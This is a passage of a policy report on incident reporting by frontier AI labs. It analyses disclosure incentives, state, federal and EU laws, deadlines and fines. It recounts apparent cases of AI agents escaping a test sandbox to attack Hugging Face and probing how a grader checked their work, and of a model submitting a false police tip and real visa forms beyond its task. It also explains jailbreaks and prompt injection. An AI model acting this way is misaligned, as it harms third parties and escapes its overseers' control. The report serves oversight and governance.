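Labs' terms of service can make it less likely that an outsider will find a fault the lab already knows about, whatever the lab intends by them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that these terms often forbid outsiders to do safety research on a lab's models, under threat of a ban or legal action. The report was written by academics whom California's governor had asked in September 2024 for advice on regulating the most capable models. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking for protection from such penalties.

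The rule, like any fine or reward for reporting, works only if the people who decide whether to report know about the finding. At OpenAI in early July they did not, because the warnings had stayed with another team.

### Why outsiders don't treat silence as bad news

In theory, customers could force labs to disclose by assuming the worst about any lab that says nothing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out this argument separately in 1981. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises their result, which economists call "unravelling": if a company can prove any true claim about itself, it ends up revealing everything.

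Suppose five labs sell similar models, and each knows how safe its own model is. If customers knew too, they would pay $100 a month for the safest, then $80, $60, $40 and $20 for the others. If all five labs stay silent, customers can't tell the models apart and will pay only the average, $60, for each. The labs with the $100 and $80 models therefore publish their test results. Customers can now work out that the remaining models are worth $40 on average, so the lab with the $60 model publishes too. That reduces the average to $30, and the lab with the $40 model publishes. Only the lab with the least safe model stays silent, and customers can work out that its model is the least safe.

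The argument depends on customers knowing that each lab has results to publish. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when it wouldn't help a competitor. One of his answers was that outsiders can't tell whether the managers have any information. A company that has found nothing usually can't prove it, so a company with bad news can pretend that it found nothing.

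Suppose the same five prices apply, each lab is equally likely to have tested its model or not, and customers can't tell which labs have tested. An untested model is worth $60 on average. Of ten equally likely cases, five are untested models and five are tested models, one at each price. If the labs whose tested models are worth $40 and $20 also keep quiet, a silent lab's model is worth (5 × 60 + 40 + 20) ÷ 7, or about $51, to customers. The two labs with unsafe models therefore gain by hiding their results, while the lab whose model is worth $60 still prefers to publish.

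AI labs fit Dye's description well. Outsiders rarely know which tests a lab has run, and even the lab may not know what its records contain, as when Anthropic overlooked the January incident. A silent lab may be hiding something, may have found nothing, or may never have looked.

Labs can also choose how hard to look. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) extends Dye's model to companies that privately decide how likely they are to obtain evidence, and pay more for a higher chance. Suppose that a law requires labs to report what they know, and that a search of old records has a 20% chance of turning up the finding from the example above. The search would then cost the lab an expected 0.2 × (50 − 5) = $9m, plus staff time. The lab might decide not to search, in which case the law would have reduced what anybody knows. An undetected fault can cause an expensive accident, which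 gives labs a reason to search, but a duty to report without a duty to test weakens that reason.

Unravelling also assumes that customers care about what the company is hiding. They will pay less for a model that might delete their files, but they have much less reason to pay less when a lab fails to warn a competitor about a faulty training method. Yet warnings of that kind matter most for preventing accidents elsewhere.

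The available figures suggest that little unravelling has happened. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on what they published. The average score was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about what the companies were doing to reduce them. The index measures general openness rather than disclosure of particular findings, but the scores should have been much higher if customers punished silence as the theory requires.

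### What labs have promised to tell governments

Labs have made some voluntary promises to inform governments. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, compared their policies as of November 2025. Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than the company's basic safeguards, called the "ASL-2 Standard". Google DeepMind said just that it would "aim to" share relevant information with the appropriate authorities. The policy applied only if a model had reached one of the company's thresholds for dangerous abilities and posed a serious risk to the public that the company had not reduced, and if sharing would help make AI safer. The institute found no such promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

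Each company decides whether its own conditions apply. Both promises also concern what a model can do, so an incident does not trigger them. Under this wording, Anthropic could have discovered its intrusions into real companies without having to notify the government, provided that the models already had the stronger protections. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at any of the five companies.

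A company can also rewrite its promises. Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety policy in February 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, this version dropped a commitment to pause development if the company could not keep its models safe.

Chinese law already requires AI companies to report some things to the authorities, but the rules the Future of Life Institute lists mainly concern illegal content and users who misuse a service. Z.ai told the institute that it had also set up round-the-clock contacts with government agencies for particular risks.

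Joint promises are broader but vaguer. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies agreed to publish safety information and give more detail to trusted parties, including their home governments. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to tell one another about security flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement covers risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The Future of Life Institute could not establish how, or how much, the companies use it.

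Since May 2026 the US government has been able to find out more for itself. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, access to their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated similar agreements (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. These tests make it harder for a lab to hide a dangerous ability, particularly in hacking, biology or chemistry, CAISI's main subjects. They are less likely to reveal that a model cheated during training or escaped from a sandbox months earlier. The agreements are voluntary, and at the time CAISI had no permanent basis in law.

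On 29 September 2026 six companies signed an accord at the White House. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four parts: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them. The companies don't have to send any of these reports to the government. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal duties.

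The companies have since agreed to appoint the internal team and the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Still, auditors could weaken the problem that Dye described. If an auditor published which tests a lab had run and whether it had held back any serious result, customers and officials would no longer have to guess what the lab's silence meant. They would still have to guess if the auditor reported only to the board.

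### Which risks companies report willingly

Even when the law requires reports, people often don't make them. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that few people complied with a requirement to report adverse reactions to vaccines. They conclude that reporting systems work better for "common interest risks", which reporters themselves want others to know about, or when they include safe harbours or other incentives. For a common interest risk, b is high compared with c, so a company will often report without much pressure.

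The reports labs choose to publish fit this pattern. The Future of Life Institute lists eight reports by OpenAI between February 2024 and October 2025 on people who had misused its models, for example for propaganda, and Anthropic and Google have published similar ones. Such reports present the lab as having caught an outsider's wrongdoing, whereas a report that its own training produced a deceptive model makes the lab look at fault. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents of their own in 2026, but these disclosures began after a victim had gone public.

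Bommasani and colleagues cite the energy industry as a warning. Energy companies understood a good deal about how their products affected the climate but did not fully share it with policymakers or the public. The knowledge threatened their main business, and the damage fell mostly on other people.

Dangerous behaviour by AI models lies somewhere between these cases. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any lab could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Each lab therefore gets some of the benefit when its warning helps a competitor avoid an accident. But it also benefits from warnings that other labs send, so it may leave the burden of sending them to others. Fear of regulation also gives all the labs a reason to keep their warnings private,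 even from the government.

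## Deciding which behaviour must be reported

Labs volunteer little about their own faults, so a government that wants this information has to require reports and define what they must contain. A reporting threshold is the test for whether a lab must report an event. If the threshold is too high, officials receive reports only of disasters they would have heard about anyway. If it is too low, they may receive more reports than they can read, and labs have a reason to look less closely at their models.

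The threshold is one part of a larger design. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and identified seven choices that a designer has to make:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from accidents, or holding companies responsible |
| Who sends and receives reports | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, employees, governments |
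| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights |
| How far the danger has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| What follows a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action |

The goal of a reporting system affects most of the other choices in its design. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because a company that expects a fine is unlikely to volunteer its mistakes. Preventing accidents at other labs is a learning goal, which favours a low threshold for reporting and lenient treatment of the lab that reports. But mandatory systems usually cover only severe harm, and the AI laws passed so far in the United States are similar.

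### Which labs and models

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, was the first of these laws. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model whose training uses more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Labs with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, but smaller labs must report incidents too.

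The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same limits. New York exempts academic research at universities in the state. A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, since labs run the same models in these states and elsewhere. But the Illinois reporting duty does not begin until 1 January 2027, and the New York State Legislature gives the same start date for its law. Only California's law applied during the incidents of summer 2026.

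A lab can calculate before training whether it will exceed 10²⁶ operations, so it knows its duties in advance. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the limit. The Chinese lab DeepSeek's latest models did not, even though US government tests suggested that they were far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. More efficient training could also produce dangerous models below the limit. From 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to make the change.

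A bill in Congress would instead let officials decide which models are covered. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set thresholds, with particular weight given to what a model can do. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists the bill's referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce as its latest step.

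Governments care more about what a model can do than about how much computing power it took to train. But nobody knows a model's abilities until someone tests it, so a lab might escape a law based on abilities by testing little. A government could instead use computing power to decide which labs have duties, then apply those duties to all of those labs' models. SB 53 only encourages reports about models below its computing limit, so a large lab would not have to report that a small research model had escaped from its sandbox.

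### Training, testing and internal use

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI never intended to release one of the two models involved. A law that covered only released models would miss such cases. SB 53 avoids this gap because its definition of an incident does not mention release, and incident reports must state whether the incident involved internal use.

SB 53 is less clear about models still in training. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a lab could argue that a model partway through its first training run does not yet qualify. The gap is probably small in practice, because models mostly learn to act as agents in the later stages of training, when a large model may already have passed the threshold.

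In evaluations, labs deliberately try to make their models lie and escape, so a duty to report every success would fall hardest on the labs that test most. The state laws therefore exclude deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to bring it out. Moran's bill has a narrower exclusion, which applies only if the evaluation alone produced the behaviour, the model is not in production, and the behaviour does not indicate that the model would act similarly after deployment.

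Labs often can't tell whether a model would behave the same way outside a test. For example, the Anthropic researchers who deliberately trained a reward-seeking model did not know how it would behave outside their simulations. If labs may apply the exclusion whenever they are unsure, it could cover most bad results. Requiring them to report those uncertain results would give them many more to report.

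### Events that cause harm

All three state laws list the same four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm.
3. A lab loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to produce such behaviour, and in a way that shows a material increase in catastrophic risk.

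A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

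These conditions exclude some serious events. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the lab would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt or a catastrophe followed. Arnold and Llerena argue that labs should have to report stolen models and loss of control even when no harm results.

The European Union's AI Act also defines reportable incidents by the harm they cause, but its threshold is much lower. Its definition of a serious incident includes the death of one person, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Wei and Heim find the definition somewhat ambiguous and note that it combines safety and rights incidents, which most reporting systems in other industries keep separate. The Act's code of practice,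 which labs can sign to show that they comply, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the lab.

Moran's bill covers far more:

| Finding | State laws | EU AI Act and code | AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Only if death, injury or catastrophe follows | If serious harm follows, or as a serious security breach | Yes, including credible attempts |
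| Model evades control | Only if death, injury or catastrophe follows, or if it deceives the lab in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk | If serious harm follows, or as a serious security breach | Yes, including attempts |
| Near miss | Only if it meets the deception test | Not as an incident | Yes, if only luck prevented serious harm |
| Dangerous ability | Not as an incident | Not as an incident | Yes |

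A lab would have to report any of these events within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that it had happened, and sooner if there was an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders and several committee chairs about the urgent cases within 48 hours and the rest within 30 days.

Another U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026), keeps the term "critical safety incident", but three of its four triggers require no harm.

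### The Hugging Face breach under California's law

The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined that category's conditions in July 2026 and found it uncertain whether the breach met any of them.

The first condition is deception. After getting past OpenAI's restrictions, the agents tried to complete its test with stolen information, which may count as deceiving the company. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide this. METR later found that agents wanted to learn how the grader would check their work, which makes deception more plausible because it suggests they hoped to disguise improper work.

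The breach also had to happen outside an evaluation designed to produce it. It happened during ExploitGym, an evaluation meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena know of nothing in ExploitGym's design that anticipated an attack on a real company, so the breach probably meets this condition.

The hardest condition to meet is a material increase in catastrophic risk. The agents' conduct matches two types listed in the legal definition, an unsupervised cyberattack and the evasion of a developer's control, but the definition also requires a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena think the breach fell far short of that scale. A lawyer could reply that the condition concerns future risk rather than past damage, and that a model's attack on a stranger's servers to pass a test is evidence of such a risk.

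California took the narrower view and found that the breach fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, SB 53, said Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the incidents at Anthropic and a similar one at Meta did not trigger the law either. The case for reporting Anthropic's incidents was even weaker under the deception test, because people had left the internet connection open and the models did not need to deceive anyone to use it.

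On 21 August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models in training and evaluation. It wanted labs to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. Engadget reports that OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models that bypass a lab's own internal security. The monitoring proposal would have covered the Hugging Face breach, but its wording did not expressly require labs to report what they found. It also left out models that deceive their own lab without affecting anyone else.

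OpenAI requested its amendment very late in the legislative year. Lawmakers finished their session in the week of 4 September, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmakers conclude the legislative session. Here’s what they passed* (2026). They do not appear to have passed the amendment. They did approve SB 813 on 31 August, which would create a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks, according to MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026). Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that OpenAI has backed four Californian AI bills, including one to create such a framework, and called on Congress to set mandatory national rules.

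### A definition based on control

In October 2026, the federal agencies responsible for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and civilian cyber defence (CISA) published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines a control incident as one or more AI agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. Those limits may define the task or keep humans in charge, and they may be explicit or implicit. The incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it need not involve harm, deception or any effect outside the lab.

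An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. Three cases show how this works.

In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that a model ignores its safeguards, for instance to get help writing malicious software. A jailbreak is not a control incident, no matter how much harm results, because the user directed the model to act as it did.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page with a hidden command to send private files to a stranger. The agencies' guidance explicitly treats the resulting actions as instructed, so they are not a control incident either. If the agent went further by itself, for example by switching off a monitor the attacker had not mentioned, that extra step could still count as one.

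The Hugging Face breach is clearly a control incident, because nobody told OpenAI's agents to leave their test environment or attack another company. Anthropic's intrusions probably qualify too. Anthropic had told its models to attack a target, but the target was fictional and real companies were outside the task. The guidance lists exploiting a misconfiguration due to human error as an example of a control incident, so the intrusions can qualify even though a person caused the faulty connection.

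The definition helps direct each report to people who can use it. A jailbreak mainly shows a lab how outsiders misuse its model, whereas a control incident shows that something may be wrong with the training or containment, and other labs may have the same problem. The definition also separates the source of an attack from its target, so the same event was a control incident for OpenAI and an ordinary cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face.

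A law that adopted the definition would need to clarify it, because the agencies do not say when an action is "significant" and leave a scale of severity to future work. Labs may also not know at first whether an agent was following hidden instructions. They should therefore report first and classify the event later. Otherwise, they could delay a report by saying they were still looking for an attacker.

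### Near misses and faults

The same guidance defines a control near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. If a lab counts only a full escape as an incident, an example might be an agent that gets through one layer of its sandbox but not the next.

One reason to collect near misses is that there are so many of them. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and less than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. If AI incidents followed the hospital pattern, a law limited to major harm would cover fewer than one in a hundred. Nobody knows whether they do, since hospital staff report many routine slips that have no counterpart in an AI lab. The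 five-lab example provides a reason that doesn't depend on hospital data, because only warnings from near misses reduced the chance of any accident happening, from 83% to 59%.

Near-miss reporting is usually voluntary in other industries, and Wei and Heim find agreement among researchers that reporting a near miss should not lead to punishment, because nobody was harmed. Moran's bill would require labs to report near misses, but only where serious harm was reasonably likely and something other than the lab's safeguards prevented it, such as an outsider's action or luck. This limit keeps the number of reports down, but it would also let a lab stay silent when its first safeguard failed and its second one worked. Other labs that rely on the first safeguard alone would want to know about that failure.

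Some of the most useful warnings are about what Wei and Heim call an "issue", a condition that has not caused an incident but could lead to one later. For example, Anthropic found that its reward code had been reading the chain of thought, although no model had misbehaved. This error fits none of the state categories, and Moran's bill would cover it only if the Commerce Department used its power to add new categories. Yet OpenAI had made the same mistake and could have used the warning. Reporting systems in nuclear power and civilian aerospace seem to accept issues as well as incidents. Wei and Heim caution that reports of issues can overwhelm a system if they are mostly complaints about products, but that is less likely when only a handful of labs are reporting.

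### Dangerous abilities

A lab can also discover that a model can do something dangerous before the model does it. OpenAI found that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached a critical safety threshold in its own policy, and said the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). Astra had not harmed anyone or escaped, so this was not a critical safety incident under SB 53.

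Moran's bill would require a lab to report within seven days if the Commerce Department had designated the model. The requirement covers abilities that could materially help someone attack important software or infrastructure, or develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It also covers evidence that a model can, without prompting, substantially speed up or automate AI research, if the lab thinks this could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

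Under the state laws, labs report on their models' abilities in scheduled documents. Large labs must publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model, and every three months they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Officials might therefore learn about an unreleased model like Astra up to three months after the lab did, or later if the lab has set a longer schedule.

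Reports of abilities help prevent accidental development, because another lab using a similar method may produce the same ability without expecting it. They are also the reports most likely to reveal how far ahead a lab is, which could make a race more dangerous. So it makes sense for labs to send them to the government first and let it decide what competitors need to know.

It is hard to say when such a duty begins, because abilities usually improve gradually, and once one model can materially help an attacker, most later models can too. If every new model triggers a report, the reports do little to show which results are worrying. Arnold and Llerena suggest asking for information that would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected results, signs of advanced abilities in fields like biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Under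 that test, a lab would report the first model to reach a given level of ability, or one that reached it much sooner than the lab had predicted, but not each model that followed.

### How much a lab must know first

In California, the time limit for reporting a critical safety incident starts when the lab discovers it. In New York and Illinois, it starts once the lab knows enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, and Moran's bill has a similar rule. Reasonable belief is the better test because a lab can't delay its report by avoiding the conclusion that an incident occurred.

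It solves only part of the problem, because the deception category still requires a lab to form a belief about whether the model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has increased, both of which are difficult to judge. Arnold and Llerena point out that incident reports are meant to help answer such questions, so a law should not make the duty to report depend on already having the answers.

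The duty to report would apply sooner if it were triggered by something staff can observe directly. The OpenAI staff who dismissed the alarm of 27 June would hardly have concluded that their models were deceiving them in a way that increased catastrophic risk. But a team had noticed in May that agents had reached the internet. A rule requiring a report whenever an agent reached a system outside its limits would have applied then. The law would also have to treat what a monitoring team knows as known to the company, or the same gap between teams could delay the report.

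Clear wording matters because companies use vague wording to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe how US car manufacturers answered a safety regulator's unclear requests by denying that defects existed or that they affected safety. One manufacturer later recalled cars for the same problem the regulator had raised. Wei and Heim also cite research on state laws that required companies to disclose data theft unless the data was encrypted. Companies used this exemption even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

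Labs can report early if the first report is short. Wei and Heim suggest a brief notice soon after discovery, with details to follow once the lab has investigated. Moran's bill takes this approach and would require labs to supplement their reports as new facts emerge. The state laws allow labs to amend their reports but don't require it. The original report needs little more than a date, a short description and why the event qualifies. For the Hugging Face breach, a report with only those details would have left out most of what Arnold and Llerena wanted to know, including what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to detect the attack, and how hard it was to stop.

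### Too many reports or too little testing

A low threshold could produce so many reports that officials would have trouble finding the few that mattered. Moran's bill covers any behaviour, however minor, that suggests a model is trying to deceive its evaluators or get around safeguards. Models that cheat on programming tasks often behave this way. If one in 100,000 of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned had contained something reportable, that search alone would have produced about 4,800 reports.

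A lower threshold could also lead labs to test less. A duty to report already gives them a reason not to search their records, and a lower threshold strengthens that reason by making more findings reportable. Arnold and Llerena see the same problem in duties that apply only when a lab carries out a risk assessment. If the law sets no minimum requirements for the assessment, the lab can do it badly or skip it.

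Periodic summaries can solve most of the first problem. A lab would immediately report any control incident that reached outside systems, and every three months would send counts of lesser incidents and near misses, with a full description of one example of each new kind. The 4,800 reports might then become one document. Arnold and Llerena add that many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, may not need to be reported very quickly, so staff could deal with them first. They also cite an argument by METR and similar organisations that regular reports spare labs from rushing their assessments just before a release.

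The state laws provide for quarterly summaries but say little about what these should contain. Charnock and colleagues propose contents that would let officials judge how much damage a misbehaving internal model could do. A lab would report which tasks its internal models perform, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. It would also describe how it had tested its safeguards and which worrying behaviours it monitors for. Charnock and colleagues suggest updating the scores on tests of AI research ability every 90 days or after each major change to an internal model, whichever comes first.

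Summaries do not solve the second problem. The state laws require a summary of "any assessment" of the risks from internal use, so a lab that has made no assessment has nothing to send. Large labs must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess these risks, but each lab writes its own framework.

A minimum testing duty would stop labs from saving money by not looking for dangerous behaviour. The law could require labs to keep their agents' transcripts for a set period, search those transcripts for specified behaviours, and test new models for dangerous abilities before staff use them widely. From 2028, large labs covered by the Illinois law will need an annual independent audit of whether they follow their frameworks, and the same auditors could check that the searches took place.

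But fixed tests go out of date, and a lab may run only the listed ones. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have narrow powers to change the reporting rules as knowledge improves, and testing rules would need the same flexibility. A lab could also meet the duty with a search too weak to find anything. An auditor could check for this by planting known examples of bad behaviour among the transcripts and publishing the share that the lab's monitor catches. Anthropic tested its own monitor in a similar way and found that it caught about 90%. Suppose two labs each report nine incidents, but one lab's monitor catches 90% of the planted examples and the other's catches 30%. If real incidents are about as easy to catch as planted ones, the first lab probably had about 10 incidents and the second about 30.

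## Deadlines, penalties and the detection of concealment

A lab that has to report an incident can still report it late or hide it. A deadline can prevent late reporting only if the lab has noticed the incident. Penalties won't deter a lab from hiding an incident unless someone is likely to discover it.

### Three clocks

A useful account of an incident can be delayed at three stages. The lab has to notice the incident, then tell somebody about it, and then give a complete account. Most reporting laws limit only the time between noticing the incident and telling somebody. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026, most of the delay came before the lab noticed them.

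In July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, work on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page requesting information about an unsolved homicide. The model submitted a false tip claiming to remember someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model's instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information, but not from submitting forms. Anthropic thought the model was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone. The police system marked the tip as spam.

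The model sent the tip on 18 July and Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days later. The police heard about it in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), so at most 11 days after Anthropic found it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable, but nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic found the tip.

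In the other episode, Anthropic gave an unreleased research model a practice copy of a visa application form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there, once in May and 19 times in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). All 20 applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* quotes a White House statement that Anthropic discovered its incidents in late September. By that account, the May application went unnoticed for about four months. If Anthropic had found it in June, it could have repaired the test before the model submitted the other 19.

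In October, almost no time passed between first notice and full report, because Anthropic published its account on the day it contacted the White House. Anthropic left out the names of most of the organisations concerned, at their request, and warned that further analysis might change its view of the police tip. OpenAI took much longer over the Hugging Face breach, publishing its technical report 36 days after its first statement.

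A deadline that starts at discovery gives a lab more time if it searches slowly. A government could instead start the deadline when the lab should have known, though lawyers would then argue about when that was. Requiring searches at fixed intervals is simpler. If labs had been required to search their transcripts every 30 days, and the search had worked, Anthropic would have found the police tip by 17 August.

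### Deadlines and fines

| Law | Deadline for the first report | Highest fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1m per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after the lab learns of the incident or has reason to believe it occurred | $1m, then $3m for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
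| EU, AI Act and its code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Duty from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day as New York's law and appears to follow it on the length of the deadline and the size of the fines. In California, only labs with annual revenue above $500 million face the fine.

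The EU's AI Act requires labs to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets specific deadlines. A lab that signs the code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Unlike the state laws, the code also sets a deadline for the full report. The lab must send an update at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

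Shortening the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours brings a report forward by at most 12 days. That would have made little difference to an event that went unnoticed for 72 days, but a shorter deadline matters much more when agents are still active. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's servers for about three days, so a lab with 15 days to report could watch a similar attack begin and end before it had to tell anyone.

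The state laws and the EU code direct these reports to officials and don't give victims a right to hear from the lab. CNA explains that all 50 US states have separate laws that make companies notify people whose data they have exposed, but these cover only certain kinds of personal information. Those laws would not have helped the Philadelphia police, who lost no data.

Publicly traded companies must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. This rule will cover Anthropic once its shares trade. But the company itself decides what is material, and the rule was written for attacks on a company's own systems, so it fits poorly when a company's model attacks somebody else.

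### How large the loss has to be

A fine changes a lab's decision only if it is large enough compared with the cost of reporting. The lab in the earlier example gains $5m by reporting and loses $50m, and it puts the chance that someone will discover its silence at 30%. It reports if b + pF > c, where F is what discovery costs it:

5 + 0.3 × F > 50, so F > 45 ÷ 0.3 = $150m

As the earlier example showed, California's maximum fine of $1m is too low even if discovery is certain. With the same certainty, New York's $3m for a repeated violation would bring the left side to only $8m. Fines for separate violations can add up, but still not to enough. If a lab hid 20 reportable events and a court fined it the Californian maximum for each, F would be $20m and the left side would be $5m + 0.3 × $20m = $11m.

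The European fine is much larger. For a lab with a worldwide turnover of $5bn, 3% is exactly $150m, so for larger labs the EU maximum is enough on paper. But a lab will plan for the fine it expects. If it expects a tenth of the maximum, its turnover would have to reach $50bn before the fine changed its decision.

The required loss falls quickly as detection improves:

| Chance of discovery (p) | Loss needed to make reporting pay (F) |
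|---|---|
| 10% | $450m |
| 30% | $150m |
| 60% | $75m |
| 90% | $50m |

Fines are only one part of F. The lawsuits and lost customers that follow discovery could easily cost a large lab more than $150m, but a lab that reports voluntarily suffers many of the same losses. Suppose discovery costs the lab the same $50m that reporting would have, plus an extra loss for having hidden the finding. That extra loss must then exceed $100m for reporting to cost less than concealment, since 5 + 0.3 × (50 + 100) = 50.

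Some existing laws can impose a loss of this kind because they punish deception. A lab that advertises its safeguards while hiding a known weakness may be misleading consumers, and CNA notes that the FTC can pursue companies for that. The Justice Department could also use laws on fraud, securities and computer crime, and argue that a lab knowingly or recklessly allowed its system to commit an offence. Neither route is certain to work, because an autonomous system's conduct is an unusual basis for a prosecution, and a lab that has said nothing about a risk is harder to accuse of lying about it.

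In November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement on AI. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the founding memorandum concentrates on people who misuse AI, such as foreign agents and fraudsters, and the effect on labs is still unclear. On 3 December the department added guidance on how prosecutors should judge a company's efforts to obey the law when it builds or uses AI. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) lists continuous monitoring and independent testing among the points the guidance emphasises. The guidance does not create a duty to report, but it would weaken a lab's reason not to look for problems if prosecutors treated labs that never looked more harshly than those that did.

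### When a larger penalty backfires

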